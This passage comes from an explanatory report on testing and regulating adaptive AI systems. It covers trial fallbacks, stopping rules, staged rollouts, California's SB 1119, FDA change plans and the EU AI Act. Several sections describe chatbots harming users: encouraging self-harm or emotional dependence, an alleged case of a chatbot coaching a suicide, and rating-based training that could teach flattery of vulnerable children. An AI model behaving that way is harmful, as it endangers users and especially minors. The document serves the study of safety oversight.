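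- **Red:** something harms participants' experience or ruins the data, such as an unreasonable number of prompts.
- **Yellow:** the program can't learn or choose actions properly, for example because data is missing.
- **Green:** someone needs to document an incident so that later analyses can allow for it.

The developers also prepared fallbacks. Every morning, the program made a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days, and the phone stored the latest schedule it had received. If the program couldn't make a schedule from its policy, it chose each prompt with a 50% probability. It left faulty new data out of the update.

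They needed all three. The program was unavailable on four days, and each time the phones of the 23 or 24 people affected used the stored schedules. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The program was working, but another part of the software had sent out schedules without waiting for all of them, so some people received blank ones. A separate fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

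The same paper describes MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis, which 122 people tried for 30 days each. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the learning program was not updated, and one person received the choice meant for another. Staff detected no excess prompts and no probabilities outside the permitted range in either trial.

In both trials, the system sometimes failed to deliver the action it recorded to the right person. These faults were not statistical, but a confidence bound depends on correct delivery. A school should spend at least as long checking that its tutor shows each child the help it has logged as it spends choosing between the normal and Bernstein bounds.

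Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations and used simulation to check whether the Oralytics program's apparent learning could be luck. They found good evidence that it had learned to send prompts in the evening to people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning prompts did not help people who brushed almost ideally and had opened the app. In a third situation, it seemed to have learned that prompts helped, but the pattern was probably due to chance.

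The trial doesn't show that Oralytics improved anyone's teeth, because everyone in it used the app and there was no comparison group. The developers planned a randomized trial as the next phase. The possible harm was also very mild. When data is lost, tossing a coin is a reasonable way to decide whether to send a toothbrushing prompt, but a dosing program has to hand the decision back to a doctor.

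### When to stop

Before a trial begins, it needs a written rule for when to stop because of harm. Medical trials often give this decision to a data and safety monitoring board, a committee separate from the people running the study. Because the committee checks the results repeatedly, it has more chances to be misled by random variation.

If a school compares two equally good policies with an ordinary 5% test after each tenth of the data, it has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference at some point. Similarly, if the school checks a lower bound every day and launches a candidate on the first day the bound shows it is safe, unsafe candidates will pass more than 5% of the time.

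Jagerman and colleagues prove that their method has at most a 10% chance of switching to a worse policy at any one time. But the program checks whether to switch after every record, and the proof doesn't limit the chance of a bad switch across all those checks. No bad switch occurred in their experiments, probably because the bounds were so cautious.

One solution is to divide δ among the looks, just as a company can divide it among successive versions of its tutor. If the nth session gets a share of δ/(n(n + 1)), the bounds hold at every look simultaneously. Wu and colleagues use a similar rule, with shares that shrink faster.

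Planning more looks at the results pushes the lower bound further below the average. For a simple pass rate after 1,000 sessions, a Hoeffding lower bound is 3.9 percentage points below the average with one look, 5.1 points below with ten planned looks, and 9.2 points below with a look after every session. More refined methods narrow these gaps, but a school that can manage with ten looks should plan only ten.

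One rule for stopping because of harm lets the school check the data as often as it likes. Suppose at most 2% of pupils may give up, and the school particularly wants to detect a rate of 6%. The school keeps a score that starts at 1. Each pupil who gives up multiplies the score by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each pupil who doesn't multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96. The school stops if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 2% or less, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, even if the school checks after every pupil.

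The rule would stop the trial if three of the first ten pupils gave up, or five of the first 64. If the true rate were 6%, the trial would stop after roughly 130 pupils on average, about eight of whom would have given up. A score that stays below 20 means only that the evidence of harm is not yet strong enough to stop the trial, and doesn't prove that the system is safe.

A stopping rule can be triggered only after harm appears. If a school enrolls 50 pupils a week and measures each pupil's reading after 12 weeks, 600 pupils will have started before the first results are in. The Oralytics trial recruited about five people every two weeks, so only about 25 had started by the time the first finished. When harm develops slowly, limiting the speed of enrollment may protect more people than the choice of statistical test.

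### Harm too rare for a small trial

A fair objection to staged testing is that small early stages will miss rare harm. If 79 people use an app and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 4%, by the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people with no cases.

The early stages still limit how many people are harmed before anyone notices. Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on successively larger groups, and the chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000.

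| People in the stage | Expected number harmed | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |

By the end of the third stage, the company would expect to have harmed about 11 people, compared with about 1,000 if it had launched straight to a million users. Although the objection is a good reason not to call the chatbot safe after the first 100 users, it doesn't justify skipping that stage.

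The table assumes that someone can recognize each case and tell that the chatbot caused it, which is often impossible. If one in 1,000 participants would attempt suicide during the trial anyway, and the chatbot doubles that rate, nobody can tell from a single case whether the chatbot caused it. A trial would need about 18,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided 5% test, and around 18 more people would attempt suicide because of the chatbot. Review boards would be right to refuse a trial designed to count such events, and few would approve one.

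Evaluators can instead look for more common warning signs, such as replies that discourage a suicidal user from calling for help. A silent deployment can count these replies without sending them to anyone. The count is only a proxy, since nobody knows how many such replies lead to an attempt, but it can justify stopping a launch before anyone is hurt. Harm that gives no such warning will usually show up only after launch, if someone is still comparing users with similar people who don't use the chatbot. (What the law requires by way of monitoring is a separate question.)

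## What the law asks for before launch and after each change

Under most product-safety law, regulators approve one version of a product. A company that changes the formula of a medicine has to go back to the regulator, but if it changes nothing, the old evidence still applies. An adaptive system may change slightly every week, so a law has to define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. If small changes count, a developer has to repeat its tests even after correcting a typo, but if only large ones count, a chatbot can change gradually for years without being evaluated again.

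California's new law on chatbots and children, American rules on medical devices and the European Union's AI Act draw this line in different places.

### Adam's Law

California's governor signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. In *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release, the lawmakers behind the bill attribute his death to coaching by ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

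The central duty in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, begins on July 1, 2027. Before a company that lets children use its companion chatbot releases a new or substantially modified version, it must write an assessment of the risks to users under 18 and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds.

A companion chatbot is one that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and video game characters (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also excludes the reading tutor, because the tutor only chooses between a hint and a worked example. It probably includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

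The assessment has to summarize the results of any evaluations of four kinds of harm:

- physical or financial harm that the company could reasonably foresee
- severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", if the company could reasonably foresee it
- highly offensive intrusions on a child's legal right to privacy
- illegal discrimination

A reply that most children would shrug off may badly hurt one who is already depressed or lonely, but a court might decide that such harm doesn't count because the law refers to "a reasonable child". The wording on physical harm has no such qualification, so self-harm should count whoever the child is. Lost learning isn't on the law's list of harms, so a chatbot that only lowered exam scores, as GPT Base did in the Turkish school, would raise no legal problem here.

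The company must also describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and explain why if it used only public benchmarks. However, the law doesn't set a passing score. A company could report a failure rate of 25%, about the rate SAFE-Teen found even with its teen-aware prompt, document some reasonable improvements, and launch.

An earlier, stricter draft would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of these harms to minors, according to the digests reproduced in CalMatters (2026). The June draft would also have required companies to assess how likely each harm was, how risks differed by age, children's known vulnerabilities, and what data from actual use showed. Legislators removed all of these requirements from the final text. Companies can still do this work, but they choose their own tests, and a company that tests less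 thoroughly will find fewer risks that it has to reduce.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because, for example, the company had no proper crisis protocol or ignored the time limits. Only a prosecutor can take action over a missing or careless risk assessment.

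### Which updates count

The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update to an AI system that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Three ordinary changes illustrate the scope of this definition.

The first is a new language model behind the same app, which almost certainly counts because it can change every reply. Even if the new model is cheaper and has the same benchmark scores, a company would have to test it to know that performance is materially unchanged. That testing is much of the work the law would have required anyway.

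Adding a memory that lets the chatbot use earlier conversations in later ones also counts, since it is plainly a new function. Choosing the tests is difficult because the chatbot may give exactly the same replies as before in a first conversation, so a benchmark of single conversations would show no change. The company would have to run a series of linked conversations with the same simulated teenager.

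A weekly update based on users' ratings is much harder to classify. Suppose that in 2% of its conversations, a chatbot encourages a teenager to rely on it instead of on friends, and each update raises this rate by 0.1 percentage points. After a year, the rate is 7.2%, although no single update made a material difference.

The definition doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with, and whether anyone can detect the change depends on that choice. The table shows roughly how many test conversations with each version are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

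| Compared with the version from | Rates compared | Conversations needed with each version |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 2.0% and 2.1% | 250,000 |
| 13 weeks earlier | 2.0% and 3.3% | 1,900 |
| 52 weeks earlier | 2.0% and 7.2% | 200 |

On the better reading, therefore, the company compares each version with the last one it assessed. This gives it a fixed baseline, which a relative risk limit should also have. With simulated users, a comparison every quarter would take few resources.

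Even this comparison can miss a change that affects only a few users, such as the harm to the targeted 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A company that judged "performance" by standard test scores would have seen no modification.

Another provision may restrict such training more than the definition does. A company may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only where necessary to provide or maintain the product the child asked for, to protect safety and security, or to deal with legal duties and claims. It is open to argument whether a company needs a child's thumbs-up ratings to "maintain" a chatbot. The company could avoid the question by training only on adults' ratings, but children would then use a chatbot adapted to adults' preferences.

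### Memory, time and forbidden behavior

Some of the law's protections apply whether or not the chatbot has changed. By default, a company must turn off memory and push notifications for children and limit each child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's.

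For users aged 16 and 17, a company may turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. For example, the controls could prevent the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations about self-harm.

Turning memory off should also make test results a better guide to what children experience, because each conversation then starts fresh, as it does in most simulated tests.

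The time limits are easy to check, but they limit exposure rather than harm. A teenager could talk to a chatbot for an hour every night for ten months without exceeding either limit.

The law also requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior with children. They include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattery out of proportion to the context. A chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device for that purpose.

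The law requires reasonable measures, so one bad reply doesn't by itself break it. That standard is realistic for a language model, but the law doesn't set a rate at which failures become unreasonable. Lawyers could disagree about whether the 15% rate that SAFE-Teen's prompt achieved on emotional dependence is good enough.

### Audits and the argument over them

Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. A chatbot that launches after that date needs its first audit before launch. After the first audit, the company needs a new one before releasing a substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032.

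The company must assess every material change, and a material change that increases risk also requires an outside audit. This is a sensible way to save effort, but an early audit depends on the company's own assessment, so a company that misses a new risk won't trigger one.

The auditor's main task is to report whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report has to cover the company's tests of its safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to run any tests. An auditor could correctly find that a company did everything in its testing plan even though the plan left out the harm that mattered, as OpenAI's testing of the GPT-4o update did.

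(SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and which one takes effect depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, is in force by January 1, 2027. The deadlines above are the same in both.)

California had earlier considered a much stricter rule. AB 1064, from 2025, would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Taken literally, that wording would cover nearly every chatbot, because no test can show that a language model will never produce such a reply. The governor vetoed the bill. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but they dropped it after other groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature.

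The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also records the arguments over SB 1119. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June draft too prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network objected that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Other groups, including Children Now and Encode, wanted a stronger bill.

The draft at that stage required annual audits and would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. The final law requires audits every two years, includes the exemption for small companies, and drops the researchers' access. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

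An audit costs a small company a larger share of its income, so the point about startups has some force, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company can run a companion app popular with lonely 14-year-olds, and this law wouldn't require anyone outside the company to examine it before 2032. An exemption based on the number of child users would have spared most startups while still requiring an audit of that app. But it would have been harder to apply, since companies often don't know how many of their users are children.

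### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

American medical device law has a longer history of dealing with software that changes. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA if it changes an authorized device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A program that retrains every few months could need a new submission each time.

In 2022, Congress authorized an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

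1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Suppose the FDA has authorized a program that suggests insulin doses. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every quarter on new patients' records, as long as the doses stay within ranges each patient's doctor has set. The protocol could require every new version to pass a safety test on fresh records, with a 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerously low blood sugar. Only versions that passed could go straight to patients. Offering the program to children would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention them.

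This comes close to approving a learning rule within limits. It also settles the statistical rules before anyone sees the results, including how to divide the permitted error among many successive versions. The plan suits a program that only adjusts two numbers in a dosing formula, but it suits a chatbot less well because nobody can describe in advance how retraining will change its replies. The manufacturer could still specify the tests that every version must pass, but those tests would have to replace that description.

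Some changes happen without any decision by the manufacturer. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative system's performance can drift without one. If a company builds its device on another firm's language model, that firm may also update the model without asking. The same problem will arise in California for companies that rent the model behind their chatbot, because they can't assess an update they don't know about.

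### A proposal for generative devices

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about medical devices that use AI that produces text or images. The paper shows what the FDA is considering, but it isn't binding. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA doesn't address whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

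The most detailed account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions. The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, to pointing a patient toward a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be.

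A program that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy would therefore rank low in risk. One that advises on adjusting a daily insulin dose would rank high, even though it only provides information. A program that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision would carry less risk than one that ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a program's rank, and a program for patients could rank higher because patients are less able than clinicians to spot a mistake.

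A device's position on the two axes would determine how much evidence its manufacturer has to collect, in two steps. *Benchmarking* would test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten abilities, including recognizing emergencies, staying within its intended role over a long conversation, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. A device would lose marks for sending everyone to the emergency room or for sending too few people. The people or programs scoring the answers would have to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer.

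*Clinical confirmation* would follow, using one of five methods, listed here in order of increasing rigor and contact with patients: past patients' data, silent deployment, actors playing patients, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and studies that follow new patients. The last would not always be necessary.

After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results with the thresholds from before launch. This settles what to compare against, a question California's definition leaves open, and it would catch a chatbot that got slightly worse every week. But it would work only while the benchmarks remained a fair test. The FDA warns that public test questions may leak into a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients.

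The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely after launch. Innolitics, a firm that advises manufacturers, strongly favors this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. The argument about versions is a good one for systems that keep changing, but Innolitics has an obvious interest in the outcome.

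Monitoring finds a failure only if someone reviews it and recognizes it. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month, one in 1,000 of them contains a dangerous reply, and clinicians review a random 1%. About 100 conversations a month will contain a dangerous reply, and the reviewers have a 37% chance of seeing none of them. The trade is reasonable for advice about poison ivy but bad for a therapy chatbot, whose users may never report the harm. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

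Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, care providers and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The strength of the argument about delay depends on how good existing care is.

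### Patients before authorization

The FDA has not authorized any generative AI device for a mental health condition. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from an app maker, Moen (2026) found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list as of September 29, 2026. The agency has cleared a few prescription apps for psychiatric conditions, including one in July for symptoms of schizophrenia, but these apps don't hold conversations.

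Whether the FDA has authorized any generative device depends on the definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that it had not. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that program, a language model talks to patients, but medical decisions follow fixed rules. The two accounts are compatible if the spokesperson didn't count devices whose generative part only handles conversation.

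Some patients can nevertheless use a generative therapy program under a pilot. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce certain requirements for devices that American companies supply under a new Medicare payment scheme. The devices must support clinician-supervised treatment for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. They must not have the potential to put patients at serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

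The first company in the FDA's digital device pilot was Dexcom, with a program for people with diabetes or at risk of it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists three more as of August 21, 2026. One of them, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. The companies have to collect data on patient outcomes, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorization later.

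The pilot resembles the supervised stage of a careful launch, but some of its conditions are troubling. The FDA may decide not to enforce certain requirements, which could include informed consent and review by an ethics board, although its page on participants gives only premarket authorization and the rules on investigational devices as examples. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, patients must still give "enhanced consent" after being told that the device is in a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data.

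A therapy program for people with significant depression also seems to have the potential for serious risk, since some of them may become suicidal. The supervising clinician is the main safeguard, and how well she can protect patients depends on how soon she hears about a bad conversation.

The FDA asks applicants for evidence of safety, a plan to reduce risks, performance goals and a schedule for reporting problems, perhaps every six months. Its list doesn't include a plan for updates. If a company changes its model in the second month, the six-month results will combine data from two versions, so the FDA should at least ask companies to record which version each patient used.

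### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*. An adaptive tutor is usually high-risk if a school uses it to evaluate pupils' learning and decide what they do next. The same is true of an AI medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because lonely teenagers confide in it.

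Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change in the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements.

When a system continues to learn after launch, changes to it don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA's change control plan is based on the same idea, but the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of an educational system normally carries out its own assessment. A tutoring company could therefore set the limits on its system's future learning and also approve them.

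Under this rule, the weekly update would need no new assessment if the provider had planned for it and the chatbot's changes stayed within the plan. An unplanned memory feature would need one if it affected compliance. The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data for its next version. The reading tutor that abandons worked examples after an unlucky start has this kind of problem.

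The Act comes closest to setting a risk limit in its rules on testing. Providers must test high-risk systems before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The provider chooses the thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose.

The Act also bans some practices for every class of system. Since February 2, 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if it materially distorts their behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting behavior is the system's objective or only its effect. A company could break it unintentionally, for example if training on ratings taught a chatbot to target children who are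 easily flattered. The ban may not protect an adult who has just lost his partner, because grief is not a disability and may not count as a social situation.

Before launch, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products can test them on real people only under a plan that a national authority has approved. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can leave at any time, and the provider must protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. An AI tutor could meet this condition by letting a teacher override its choices, but that would not undo the effect of a cruel reply on a child who has already read it. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more.

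Under the 2024 text of the Act, most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. Developers planning a launch should check the latest version of the Act for the current dates.

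### Where the law contains a number

Few of these rules would let an outsider measure a system's behavior and show that it had caused too much harm.

| Rule | Measurable limits | What it requires in writing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1119 | One hour a session and two hours a day by default; memory and notifications off by default | Risk assessment, steps to reduce risk, safety policy, audit |
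| FDA change control plan | Test results that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts | Planned changes, test protocol, assessment of risks |
| FDA discussion paper | None, because it is not binding | Nothing |
| FDA pilot | No general ceiling on harm | Data on patients, reports of problems, later application |
| EU AI Act | Thresholds that the provider chooses; six months for a real-world test, with one extension | Risk management, technical documentation, test plan |

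The numbers that legislators themselves wrote into the rules are all time limits. No rule in the table sets both a general limit on harm and the level of confidence with which a developer must meet it.

Legislatures have good reason not to write a maximum failure rate, such as "at most 1%", into law. A failure rate means little unless we know which test produced it, and a fixed limit would encourage companies to find an easier test. A documented process can also do some good, because prosecutors and auditors can later compare what a company knew with what it did.

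But a process can require a numerical limit without fixing it in the statute. Under the change control plan, the manufacturer commits to a threshold that the FDA has reviewed. California could similarly require companies to state their highest acceptable failure rate for each covered harm before testing, and to have an independent body approve it. Each update would then have to meet the same limit as the version before it.
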